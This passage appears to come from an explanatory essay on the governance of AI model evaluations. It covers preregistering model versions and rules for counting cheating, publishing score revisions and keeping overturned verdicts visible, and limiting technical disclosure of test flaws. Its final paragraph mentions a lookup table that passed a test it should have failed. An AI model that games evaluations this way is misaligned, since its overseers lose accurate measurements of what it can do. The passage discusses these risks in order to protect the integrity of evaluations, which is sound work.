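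Before an evaluation, a developer could similarly register one model version and the rule for counting cheating. This would prevent some useful retests, such as those after a software crash, unless the rules already specified when a crash justified another run. Criteria known in advance are also easier to prepare for, though a lab can reduce that problem by publishing the rules and keeping the test items secret.

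One option is to publish every revision with its reason. Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. Developers would then reveal products they never intended to release, and some might stop testing early versions. A milder rule would publish the final score and the number of versions tested. When a verdict is corrected, the old result should stay visible, because overwriting it can mislead people who had no part in the dispute. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) found that the overall score changed in 29.7% of human reviews of scientific papers after the authors replied. Some datasets keep only the later score next to the original review. When the researchers tested how well models predict a score from a review's text, using those later scores instead of the original ones changed which model performed best.

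The reasons for revising a verdict can be as sensitive as the results. If a lab explains why a lookup table passed a test it should have failed, other developers can use the explanation to write one that also passes. The lab can immediately publish the old verdict, the new one and the type of error, but share the technical details only with an outside auditor until it has repaired the test.
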